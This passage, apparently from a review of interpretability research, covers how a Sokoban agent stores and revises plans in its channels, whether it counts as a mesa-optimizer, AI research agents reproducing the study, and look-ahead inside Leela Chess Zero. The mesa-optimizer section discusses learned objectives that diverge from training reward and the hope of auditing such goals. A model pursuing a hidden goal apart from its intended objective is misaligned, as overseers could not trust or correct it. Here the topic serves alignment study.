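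The trained agent also often gained extra time by walking in a loop and returning to the same square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five moves. Each move carries a penalty of 0.1 points in their version of the game (0.01 in the original), and training discounts later rewards by 3% per move. Even the shortest loop, one step away and one step back, therefore loses 0.2 points and reduces the value of all later reward by about 6%. Training should favour these loops only when the extra time improves the agent's chances enough to outweigh both losses.

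The timing of the agent's cycles suggests that it uses them to improve its plan. The researchers trained a probe to read future box movements from the network and scored it by F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false predictions. The score was 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without a cycle, so the network's plan was worse than usual at the start of a cycle. The score rose by 0.96 points per move during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them.

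The researchers then tested whether standing still could replace walking. Six idle turns at the start removed about 75% of early cycles. When they replaced individual cycles with the same number of idle turns, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could choose to wait, and penalized waiting less than moving. These agents waited more and walked in circles less, while the total time spent on the two stayed roughly the same.

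Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing purposeful. Their experiments show that it serves the same function as waiting and that reward encourages it, but the network may not represent a decision to wait. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31%, compared with 13% for a probe that always predicted yes. The agent may wander because no push is attractive enough until a route is complete.

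### A plan laid out on the board

Bush and colleagues trained a separate DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, so where the two teams agree, their findings come from two different networks. Bush's network saw an 8×8 board without the outer walls, described by symbols for the contents of each square, and solved 97.3% of unseen ordinary levels.

For each square, they probed for the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Across the whole board, these labels form a map of arrows showing the routes of the boxes and the agent.

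Probes found both concepts in all three layers. Giving a probe the surrounding 3×3 patch as well as the square itself greatly improved its predictions from the raw board but hardly improved them from the network's memory. The network therefore seems to store each arrow at the square it concerns. To check whether the network stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up", the researchers trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. These probes did only slightly better on the network's memory than on the raw board, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the single-square ones. A network can evidently store a plan as marks on a map of the board and work out each move as it is needed.

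The plan improved in all three layers during five idle turns. As it did, the arrows appeared to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often in several places at once. Bush and colleagues inspected examples by eye and describe this as resembling a parallel search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues later studied, in their own network, how the weights extend such routes.

The examples also show how the plan changes. Sometimes the arrows led two boxes to the same target, and a few ticks later one of the boxes had a different destination. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to a detour. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of the five levels shown. An agent that kept comparing all routes should have switched in all five. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and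 stop working on them. Taufeeque and colleagues' network also failed on one simple level by trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

A test with corridors gives better evidence about how the extra time helps. In each level, a box stood next to a target at the entrance to a dead-end corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earned an immediate point but sealed the corridor, so to solve the level the agent had to push that box aside and enter the corridor first. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half the levels without any idle turns. To do so with 6, 10 and 14 squares, it needed one, two and three idle turns. Each idle turn provides three ticks, so four more squares of corridor required about three more ticks. In the decoded plans for the longest corridors, a path grew back from the far end, and once it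 reached the entrance, the plan to seal the corridor disappeared. The path's arrival changed which push the agent made, which is better evidence of planning than the timing alone, because a mark that simply spread across the board would also need longer for a longer corridor.

### Changing the plan

For the experiments that steered their agent the long way round, Bush and colleagues used 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 hand-built levels. The success rates are averages over five sets of trained probe vectors and five sets of random ones:

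| Layer edited | Player's path: probe vectors | Player's path: random vectors | Box route: probe vectors | Box route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For the player's path, the random vectors' success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points, so some of them must have worked fairly often. This may be because almost any disturbance on the short path can drive the agent off it. That explanation fits the result for box routes in layer 3 less well, because random vectors almost never worked there.

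The researchers also used editing to improve the agent's play. On 200 further corridor levels, the agent solved none without idle turns. They then added one arrow at the entrance, like the one that would be there if the path from the far end had already reached it. The agent solved levels it had always failed, so the edit had much the same effect as extra time. The same edit could work well in one layer and poorly in another, perhaps because some layers detect conflicts between routes and others revise the routes.

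Taufeeque and colleagues ran a more demanding test on ordinary hard levels, where they tried to change one step at a time. Editing a box's direction worked in 49% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success for any of them. The second figure is relevant because edits tended to fail when the new push would obviously trap a box. Editing the player's direction worked in only 7% of cases. Bush and colleagues found the reverse order, possibly because in their hand-built levels the player's two paths led to the same boxes, so nothing else in the plan favoured either path. In an ordinary level, the player has to go wherever the next push requires. In both networks, the box routes probably come first and the player's path follows from them.

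### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. For each saved version, they measured how well probes could read the two concepts and how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when given five idle turns first. The two measures rose together, and the agent benefited reliably from extra time only once the arrows were well formed.

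This correlation alone is weak evidence that one depends on the other, because almost everything about an agent improves early in training. In the longer training run by Taufeeque and colleagues, most of the benefit from idle turns appeared within the first 70 million steps. After about 200 million, it levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones, even though the agent was still getting better at the game. The benefit therefore does not simply track skill. The researchers speculate that the agent was learning by itself when to take extra time, which would make forced idle turns less helpful.

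### Which networks do this?

Both teams also looked at other designs, since the DRC might seem specially made for this task. Bush and colleagues trained one DRC with a single layer and nine ticks and another with nine layers and a single tick. Both agents contained the two concepts, improved their plans with extra time, and could be redirected by editing those plans. The deep version solved 94.2% of ordinary levels and gained 5.3% on medium levels from five idle turns, compared with 84.9% and 0.8% for the shallow one. Taufeeque and colleagues found that even DRC(1,1) refined its plans and paced, although it planned less far ahead. A network that keeps a memory between moves therefore doesn't need several ticks per move to plan.

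The ResNet has no memory, but it also represents plans. In the 24-block ResNet that Bush and colleagues trained, the box routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block and the player's path up to about the sixteenth, as though the network computed the pushes first and then the walking. Bush and colleagues could also steer the network by editing the arrows, most reliably in the first block. In a different ResNet, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan did not improve over successive moves, because the network had to compute it afresh each time. One would expect plans to improve from block to block if successive layers held separate copies of each planning step, but neither team worked out what the ResNet's layers compute.

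All these networks have an internal grid that matches the board. The LSTM without one did much worse and did not benefit from waiting. A suitable spatial layout may therefore matter more than recurrence for Sokoban. Experiments with looped networks on other tasks address the role of recurrence more directly.

Bush and colleagues also tried a second game, Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts give chase. They found little sign that a DRC(3,3) represented its path for the rest of the game, but probes could decode which squares it would visit in the next 16 moves. The decoded paths often led to a power pill or an edible ghost. A shorter horizon makes sense because the ghosts move unpredictably. The researchers call these results very preliminary, and they did not test whether editing the paths changes what the agent does. They also leave open whether a general-purpose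 network can learn to plan in an environment that isn't a grid.

### AI agents repeat the investigation

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung reported an unusual check on this work. They gave a trained Sokoban agent to six AI research agents, built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked them whether the Sokoban agent formed internal plans and how these guided its behaviour. The research agents could run experiments and read one another's results, but had no internet access. Chung also co-wrote the original study with Bush.

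The researchers had divided the original paper's results into 11 findings, and counted a finding as recovered only if the final report gave evidence for it. Over three runs, the group of agents recovered an average of 8.33 findings, or 75.8%. Two other AI research systems, with a similar amount of time for experiments, recovered between 6% and 19%. These systems tended to choose unsuitable things to probe for early on, which spoiled their later experiments. In the more successful group, one agent supervised the others and kept them on their chosen topics, and all the agents had to reconsider periodically whether their work was worth pursuing. Without these two measures, the group's score fell to 57.9%.

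The original paper had been public for more than a year, so the language models may have seen it in training. But the weaker systems ran on the same models and recovered little, which suggests that memory alone was not enough. Since the research agents were given a trained network, their work checks the analysis of that network and doesn't show that training again would produce the same plans. The agents were best at finding what the network represents, and weaker at changing its plans and explaining how it forms them. They did not discover that it builds routes from both ends.

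## What algorithm did the Sokoban network learn, and what does it optimize?

Bush and colleagues relied only on pictures of decoded plans to conclude that their Sokoban agent builds routes from both ends. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for the same process in the weights of their own DRC(3,3). They presented a revised version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, at ICLR in 2026. In 2024, with only probes and behaviour as evidence, Taufeeque and colleagues had written that they "cannot rule out multi-step heuristics", meaning that the network might have used its extra internal steps to recognize more complicated patterns rather than to extend a plan. The weights largely settle that question, but whether the network is a mesa-optimizer is still open to disagreement.

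### Routes stored in channels

The researchers sorted the network's 96 channels, 32 in each layer, into groups by hand:

| Group | Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | the direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Player movement | 10 | the direction in which the player will leave a square |
| Combined paths | 29 | a mixture of several directions |
| Next action, at the player's square | 4 | the immediate move |
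| Next action, across the board | 4 | the same move, copied to every square |
| Objects | 8 | mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| Unlabelled | 21 | unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. The network therefore represents a route as a chain of neighbouring squares, each active in the channel for the direction that leads to the next. These activations are the arrows that the probes had decoded.

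The network uses separate short-term and long-term channels to handle two boxes that have to cross the same square in different directions, where a single set of arrows would fail. Suppose the first box will go right from a square and a later one will go down. The short-term "right" channel is active there and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term channel stores the later push. Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and the stored direction passes into the short-term channel. Together, the channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%. This means that a channel is more active on a random square where the move will happen than on a random square where it won't more than 95% of the time.

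The box routes determine where the player has to walk. Certain weights copy each box route into the player's channels, shifted by one square, because the player has to stand behind a box to push it. The player's channels then grow a path from the player to the box. Four further channels pick out the direction at the player's current square, and another four spread it across the whole board for the final stage to use. After the move, the new input shows the player and any pushed box in their new positions, which erases the completed step from the plan.

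### Drawing a route from both ends

Each convolution has a small grid of weights, called a kernel. The kernels applied to the board image start the routes. Some respond to a box a few squares away and activate squares leading away from it. Others respond to a target and activate squares leading up to it. At this stage the network has only short route fragments that may be unrelated.

Other kernels lengthen the fragments by one square at a time. Along a straight corridor, the "box right" channel behaves roughly like this:

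a_new(x) = start(x) + p·a(x − 1) + q·a(x + 1) − stop(x)

Here a(x) is the channel's activation at square x, and start(x) is the contribution from the board image. The weight p extends a route forwards from the box, and q extends it backwards from the target. The last term, stop(x), is a negative contribution at walls and targets and next to boxes, without which the route would run on into them. (The full calculation also passes through the network's gates, which limit how large an activation can become.)

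Turning kernels connect the channels for different directions, so that a route can go right and then down. Their weights are smaller than those for going straight, so a route usually turns only after a straight line has stopped growing. Each of the three layers keeps and extends its own copy of the routes, which lets the network extend them several times before each move.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare these kernels to a transition model, the part of a planning program that represents what each action does. The kernels encode that a box pushed right moves one square right, and the stop signals encode that it can't enter a wall. The network learned both from reward alone. But it works out each box's route separately, so it doesn't predict whole future boards.

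### A box with two equally short routes

In the level that the researchers used to show two routes competing, a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network's activations develop as follows, counting ticks (three per move) from the start of the level:

- By tick 2, the kernels that read the board have made both routes faintly visible. "Down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's own square.
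- From tick 2 to tick 8, the straight kernels lengthen the fragments and the turning kernels add corners, until stop signals at the target or at obstacles hold them back.
- At tick 6, the last tick before the second move, the box's own square settles on "down".

The network settles on a direction because the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, while each reinforces itself, so a small lead grows. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Suppose, for example, that "down" starts at 0.51 and "right" at 0.49, and that at each tick the higher value rises by half the difference between them and the lower value falls by the same amount. The difference then doubles every tick, from 0.02 to 0.64 after five ticks, when "down" is at 0.82 and "right" is at 0.18.

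With symmetrical weights, an exact tie would last forever. In this network, "down" happens to reinforce itself slightly more strongly than "right", which breaks the tie. The inhibition acts through the same weights that, when removed, left both routes active. It does not affect the long-term channels, so the network can keep a route for later even if it conflicts with the next push.

### Giving up on a blocked route

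The network grows routes in every direction, which would be of limited use if it couldn't abandon the bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues showed how it does this on a 20×20 level with a misleading dead end. A route growing back from the target reached a fork, where it could continue straight up or turn left. It went up because the kernels for going straight are stronger, then hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall.

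At that second wall the activation became strongly negative, which is possible because this network's output gate ranges from −1 to 1 and can reverse the sign of what a layer passes on. The negative value then travelled back along the route towards the fork. The route had grown backwards from the target, so the kernels that normally extend routes forwards carried the negative value over the same squares in reverse order, without a separate mechanism. The straight option at the fork weakened, and the route to the left became active and joined the route growing from the box. The correct route formed about twelve ticks, or four moves, after the collision with the wall.

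The researchers then made the negative values near the wall positive. The network kept the bad route, which now ran through the wall. Because the experiment changes only the signal that a route is blocked, it is better evidence than Bush and colleagues' decoded plans that the network evaluates routes.

To see how often this matters beyond one hand-made level, the researchers repeated the intervention on moments from 512 levels. They chose moments when a planned step had lost more than half of its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Forcing that neighbour to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9% for the short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also come from the winner-takes-all mechanism and from rules for avoiding pushes that trap a box. Because they selected cases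 in which backtracking seemed likely, the figures don't measure the share of all abandoned routes that backtracking accounts for.

### Testing the account

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing what they carry over from earlier moves should hurt performance much more than doing the same to other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on medium-difficulty levels. They replaced the activations in a group of channels with those the network would have had if it had started from a blank memory on the previous board. This removes anything built up over a longer time but keeps what the network can work out in a single step.

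Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that difference might come from the number of channels, but doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels. The other channels still matter, and the researchers think some of them hold rules that help on harder levels.

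They also tested the labels by editing channels to make the agent choose a different next move, over 10,000 moves. Editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for their earlier probes. Each figure has a margin of error of more than two points, so this is at most a small improvement. Editing the player's channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probes. Player channels matter only while the player is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was, so a moderate score is expected if their explanation is right.

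A stronger test of the explanation is whether it helps to repair the network. On boards much larger than those in training, the network's routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. If each extension passes on 80% of the activation, for example, only about 4% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, leaving 54% after the same distance. The researchers got the network to solve a 40×40 level by scaling up its kernels in this way. They give the factor as 1.4 in the main text, but in an appendix they say that 1.2 solves the level and show the network stuck in a loop at 1.4. Too large a factor could plausibly do harm because it strengthens every route fragment, including bad ones. The network's final stage only accepts 10×10 boards, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe to choose moves on larger ones.

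Finally, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks with different random starting weights. All four developed similar kernels for extending routes forwards and backwards, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The new networks had between 28 and 36 planning channels, compared with 38 labelled by hand in the original. The original's count here is 38 rather than 59 probably because it leaves out the channels that combine directions. So the algorithm is not specific to one training run. However, all five networks share the same design and the same game, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer, or a convolutional network without recurrence, may learn something different.

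### What makes one route win?

A classical search program stores a plan separately from its score. A chess program, for example, stores a sequence of moves and a number that rates the final position. In the Sokoban network, the same activations represent both. Their location and direction encode the route, and their strength determines whether the network keeps it. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore treat these activations as the counterpart of a value function, which estimates future reward in reinforcement learning. Positive and negative values spread along a route in both directions until they settle.

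These values do not match the reward the network was trained on. The agent loses 0.1 points per move, so ten extra moves cancel the point it gains by putting a box on a target. But the path activations do not reflect the length of a route.

The network usually finds the shortest route anyway. Routes grow at a similar pace, so the shortest one tends to connect first, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then strengthens it and removes the others. Breadth-first search finds shortest paths for much the same reason. It explores everything one step away, then two steps away, and so on, so the first route to reach the goal is a shortest one, and it never has to compare lengths.

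To separate length from timing, the researchers built a level with a long route and a short one. They started the network with both routes drawn up to two squares from the target, so that neither had a head start. The network extended both and chose the longer one, because that route had the higher activation when it reached the target. The test used one level and an artificial starting state, so it provides little evidence about how often the agent wastes moves in normal play. But it shows that the preference for short routes comes from the order in which routes connect.

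Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's mesa-objective from its behavioural objective, which is the one an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of what the system does. Someone who watched the Sokoban agent play ordinary levels might well infer that it prefers short routes because of the step penalty, but the network applies no such criterion when it chooses between routes for a box. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the mismatch is harmless here. It is also much less serious than having a planner that competently pursues the wrong goal.

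The component that looks most like an objective, an explicit estimate of future reward, does not select plans. The network's final stage computes this estimate from a plan that already exists, and the estimate does not feed back into the choice of route. Taufeeque and colleagues think the estimate is probably a count of the active squares in the path channels, which would make it sensitive to the plan's length.

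### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and that it settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. In the paper and in a conference talk, they argued that the network has a counterpart for each part of a search algorithm. The path channels represent plans, the extension kernels act as a transition model, and activation strength serves as a value function that selects among plans. Training on reward produced all of this without anyone designing it, and the plans control an agent that acts in an environment.

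The researchers have varied how they describe what the network learned. The full title of the 2025 version refers to "a transition model and value function". In the talk they called the value function "sort of a value function", and in the ICLR abstract they used the phrases "part of a learned transition model" and "planning-like algorithm". This caution is reasonable, because the 2019 definition has two parts, a search and an explicitly represented objective, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

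It is fairly clear that the network searches. It holds rival routes at the same time, drops those that run into walls, and returns to an alternative it had passed over. It is less clear whether it compares whole plans. It chooses between directions at individual squares. Activation spreads back from squares further along each route, so choosing "down" over "right" at the box's square amounts to an indirect comparison of two routes. But no single number represents a complete route, as total minutes do for the delivery planner, and the researchers found nothing that scores a complete solution for all four boxes.

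The network represents a condition that a route has to meet. The object channels mark the targets and the stop signals mark where a box can't go, so a good route links a box to a target without passing through a wall. If a pass-or-fail condition like this counts as an objective function, the network qualifies, but so do much simpler systems. The post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, about the project at the research group FAR AI that led to the Sokoban work, describes a network that marks every dead end in a maze and fills it back to the nearest junction, leaving only the path. Since the network can connect any two points, the post classes it as "technically a learned optimizer", but one with too narrow a range of goals to be much use for studying more capable ones.

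The Sokoban network does considerably more than the maze network, and it seems right to say that it learned to search, since it evaluates several candidates and selects among them. It fits the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer less well. Its choice between valid routes depends on a mixture of growth speed, the extra strength of straight lines and a slight bias towards "down", none of which is an objective that the network represents. It therefore doesn't meet a definition that requires a stored criterion for ranking whole plans.

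Hubinger and colleagues cared about search because they worried about systems that push the world in a coherent but unsafe direction, and they assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives. They admitted in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. The Sokoban network is one case in which a search process came without a single, separate goal. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that if language-model agents search internally, researchers will be able to find, audit and correct their goals. But the Sokoban network has no stored goal to which researchers could add the missing step penalty, so they would have to change the kernels that make routes grow and compete.

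### What remains unexplained

Twenty-one channels have no label, and the labels on the others are incomplete. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activation from the positions of objects and the agent's future moves, using a linear formula. The average correlation was 66% for the box channels, 48% for those that combine directions and 40% for the unlabelled ones. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because a linear formula can't capture a route that builds up gradually or an alternative that the network later rejects.

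Some of the network's behaviour has not been explained yet. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets rather than in every direction, but only when the two are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, can change which plan the network picks in ways unrelated to which plan is better.

The agent also sometimes saves walking by pushing one box part of the way, switching to a second, and then returning to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how or when it switches. They also report, in informal notes on individual channels, that disabling one channel led to slightly longer solutions on some levels. Some part of the network may therefore take the number of moves into account, even though the activations that select a route for a single box do not.

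## Does a chess network look ahead or recognise patterns?

The Sokoban agent learned to plan from reward, without example plans to copy. The network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program, learned by contrast from the results of an explicit search. Researchers have asked whether it learned to look ahead itself or only to recognise the kinds of position in which a search would favour a certain move. The pattern-recognition explanation is hard to rule out in chess because good human players find many strong moves at a glance.

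### Learning from the results of a search

Leela combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each position in the tree, the network gives a probability for every legal move (the policy) and an estimate of the game's outcome (the value). The search visits a move more often if it has a high policy probability or leads to positions with good values. Leela then plays the most visited move.

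Leela's games against itself provide the training data. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains, training adjusts the value to match the result of the game, and the policy to match each move's share of the visits. If the search made N_m of its N visits to move m, and the network gives that move a probability of p_m, the policy's loss is

−Σ (N_m / N) · log p_m

where the sum runs over all legal moves. Suppose that a search makes 600 visits, with 480 to a knight sacrifice, 90 to a retreat and 30 to a pawn move. The loss is lowest if the network gives these moves 80%, 15% and 5%. The sacrifice may look bad until one has followed it for several moves, but the network has to rate it highly in a single forward pass. Training therefore rewards the network for compressing a search into one pass. The figure of 600 is realistic: Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer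 Model*, used games with about that much search per move to train newer Leela networks.

Leela is therefore weaker evidence that training produces planning unaided than the Sokoban agent is, because programmers wrote the search that supplied Leela's training targets. But the network receives only the visit counts from that search, not its steps. It could match those counts by learning to look ahead or by learning very good rules of thumb.

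Leela's design makes it easier to find out whether the network looks ahead or recognises patterns. The older networks were convolutional, and Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that information needed at least seven steps to cross the board from corner to corner. The newer ones are transformers that treat each of the 64 squares as one item in a sequence, so any square can draw on any other within one layer through attention heads. For every pair of squares, each head computes a number that controls how much one square takes from the other, giving 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per head. The version researchers have studied most has 15 layers with 24 heads each, and 109 million weights. It scores a move from the final activations at only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

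Many heads learned to follow the moves of one type of piece, but they are not always right. In one newer network, Lc0's developers found a head that normally picks out the enemy pieces able to reach a given square. For the square f6, it also picked out a knight on d4, even though a knight can't move there from d4. The developers think the head only approximates the rules of chess, by looking for the right types of piece at any knight's, bishop's or rook's distance from the square.

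### How strong can a network be without search?

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to predict how Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that uses search, rates moves. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. Their largest network has 270 million weights. To play, it rates every legal move in the current position and plays the one it rates highest, without examining the moves that could follow.

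Against humans in fast online games, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament between programs, and on 10,000 puzzles that required the complete solution, the results were:

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy alone | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
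| Leela with 400 search steps per move | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The compression is impressive but incomplete. By the usual rating formula, Leela with search should score about 96% against its own policy.

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so Ruoss and colleagues conclude that their network did not memorize the answers and that it approximates Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The first conclusion is sound. The network's outputs do approximate Stockfish's, but a different procedure could produce similar outputs, and they did not examine the network's internals. They also tested smaller networks that had different numbers of layers but the same number of weights. Those with 2, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles. A step-by-step calculation would need several layers,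 but a good set of rules of thumb might need them too.

In overwhelmingly won positions, the network scored several moves close to 100% and sometimes switched between ways of winning without completing any of them. It had no memory of earlier moves, so it could not continue a plan it had begun.

### A future move that affects the present one

Jenner and colleagues provided the first direct evidence of look-ahead inside Leela, using its network without the search. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning first move and a solution at least three moves long, counting each player's turn as one move. They kept only the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

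In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. Sacrifices like this are common in the filtered set, where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The main effects were weaker in the other puzzles, so the averages partly reflect this choice of puzzles.

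The researchers then patched in activations from slightly altered positions, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the middle layers, the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) became important, and in the late layers the target square of the first move (g6) did. Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, compared with 0.55 for the most damaging of the 61 squares without a special role in each puzzle.

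One attention head seems to carry this information back to the present decision. Its attention weight for the link from the third move's target to the first move's target was the largest of its 4,096 weights in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the head is probably one route among several.

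Another experiment tested whether the network computes what a piece could do after a future move. In puzzles longer than three moves, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads that follow the type of piece making that move, such as the rook heads if a rook was due to land there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is perhaps the study's best evidence of looking ahead, because the network depends on what the piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

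The 92% accuracy of their probe needs more care. The probe takes the first move's target square as given and scores each square y as a possible target for the third move:

score(y) = (U·h_y) · (V·h_1)

Here h_y and h_1 are the activations at square y and at the first move's target, and U and V are learned matrices. The probe's 15% accuracy on an untrained copy of Leela is a weak baseline, because a trained network contains information about attacks and mobility. A probe might use that information to compute the third move even if the network never computed it. Comparing Leela with a weaker trained network would be a stricter test. The 92% accuracy applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line of play.

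Jenner told Filan that when the interventions had an effect, it was large, but that in some puzzles they had none. He guessed that look-ahead always runs to some extent and that rules of thumb often determine the move without it. In an online discussion of his team's work, he said that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

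He also thought it unlikely that Leela contains a separate, replaceable goal. Any search inside it would probably rely on many chess-specific rules and might include no representation of the aim of winning. In that case, Leela would not meet the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer even if it compared several lines of play.

### Further ahead, but not in every position

Cruz extended the analysis to longer solutions and found traces of the player's own fourth move (the seventh move overall, counting the present move as the first). A probe could read that move's target square from Leela poorly, though better than from an untrained network. The fifth move overall was easier to read, and patching its target square often affected Leela's choice.

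The results depended strongly on the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head that Jenner and colleagues had found was most important when the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the third move lands on a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The head found by Jenner and colleagues also mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while a different head in the same layer was more active in puzzles that don't.

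This suggests a collection of specialized mechanisms rather than one general procedure for looking ahead. But the mechanisms are not tied to a particular point in the sequence of moves. The head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it involves moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. If the network had stored each combination as a whole, it is not obvious why it would reuse a component in this way.

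This head also shows signs that Leela represents alternative lines. When two good lines both fitted the head's preferred arrangement, it carried information back along each separately. It is unclear how Leela would compare the lines. Patching the squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect when those squares differed from the player's. This is puzzling, because a follow-up works only if the opponent can't prevent it, so an ordinary chess search has to take each reply into account. The replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, as Jenner and colleagues suggested.

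### Could these be patterns several moves long?

In the discussion of the paper by Jenner and colleagues, one reader argued that Leela may only recognise patterns that span several moves. A network could learn from many games that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is in the corner, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn the exceptions, such as an enemy bishop able to block the checkmate or an enemy knight guarding h4. Patching h4 would also damage such a network.

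According to this critic, look-ahead and pattern recognition generalize differently. If training had never included a bishop blocking this kind of checkmate, a pattern recogniser would miss the block, but a network that followed the moves could find it by combining what it had learned about bishops and about checkmates.

Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead are two ends of a continuous range, with no obvious point separating them. A network might learn the trick for one set of squares, for its mirror image too, for rook checkmates on any file, or for all checkmates that a piece can block, with each step making the mechanism more general. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle and cited the attention heads as evidence that it uses the same mechanisms in many different positions.

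The critic proposed a thought experiment to distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition. A network would learn both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but one tactical theme would be left out of the checkmate examples only. The network would still learn to play the right moves for that theme, and if it could look ahead to the end of them, it should also predict the checkmate. Jenner expected the network to succeed if the theme was narrow, but said that the result would depend on how much computation the two tasks shared. Success might then show only that both tasks used the same features.

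The critic later ran a simpler test on existing networks, using 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move. Leela's policy picked the right first move in slightly more than half. If Leela had found the checkmate, it should have estimated a high chance of winning, but its average estimate was only about 40% in the checkmate problems it solved, however long the solution, compared with about 30% in those it failed. It also solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, the reverse of what one would expect from a calculation that gets harder with depth.

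Jenner answered that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela, and that it had chosen a natural-looking first move without finding the reason for it. His team's filter was meant to remove such cases. The two positions are closer than they first appear, because the critic accepted that the results also fit a network that relies mostly on patterns and is occasionally helped by look-ahead, and Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

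A test of a different network on unfamiliar boards gives some evidence about generalization. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-weight transformer to predict Stockfish's best move. Before training, they removed from the data about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece, such as positions with three white queens. The network solved 54.7% of puzzles of the excluded kinds, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones, so it was not matching whole boards to stored examples.

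The network did worse the more the game differed from normal chess. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at normal chess but fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. It came last at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, against a version of Stockfish made for such variants. Mészáros and colleagues take this as a sign of the gap between such networks and programs that search. The puzzle result doesn't answer the critic's objection, because a third queen moves like any other and the familiar tactics still apply. A more direct test would remove a tactic from training and keep the pieces the same.

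Jenner and colleagues claimed only that Leela looks ahead, and the critic's objection is weaker against that claim than against the claim that Leela has a general search algorithm. The experiment on piece heads and Cruz's finding that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths both suggest that it uses something more flexible than a list of memorized combinations.

### Forgotten puzzles

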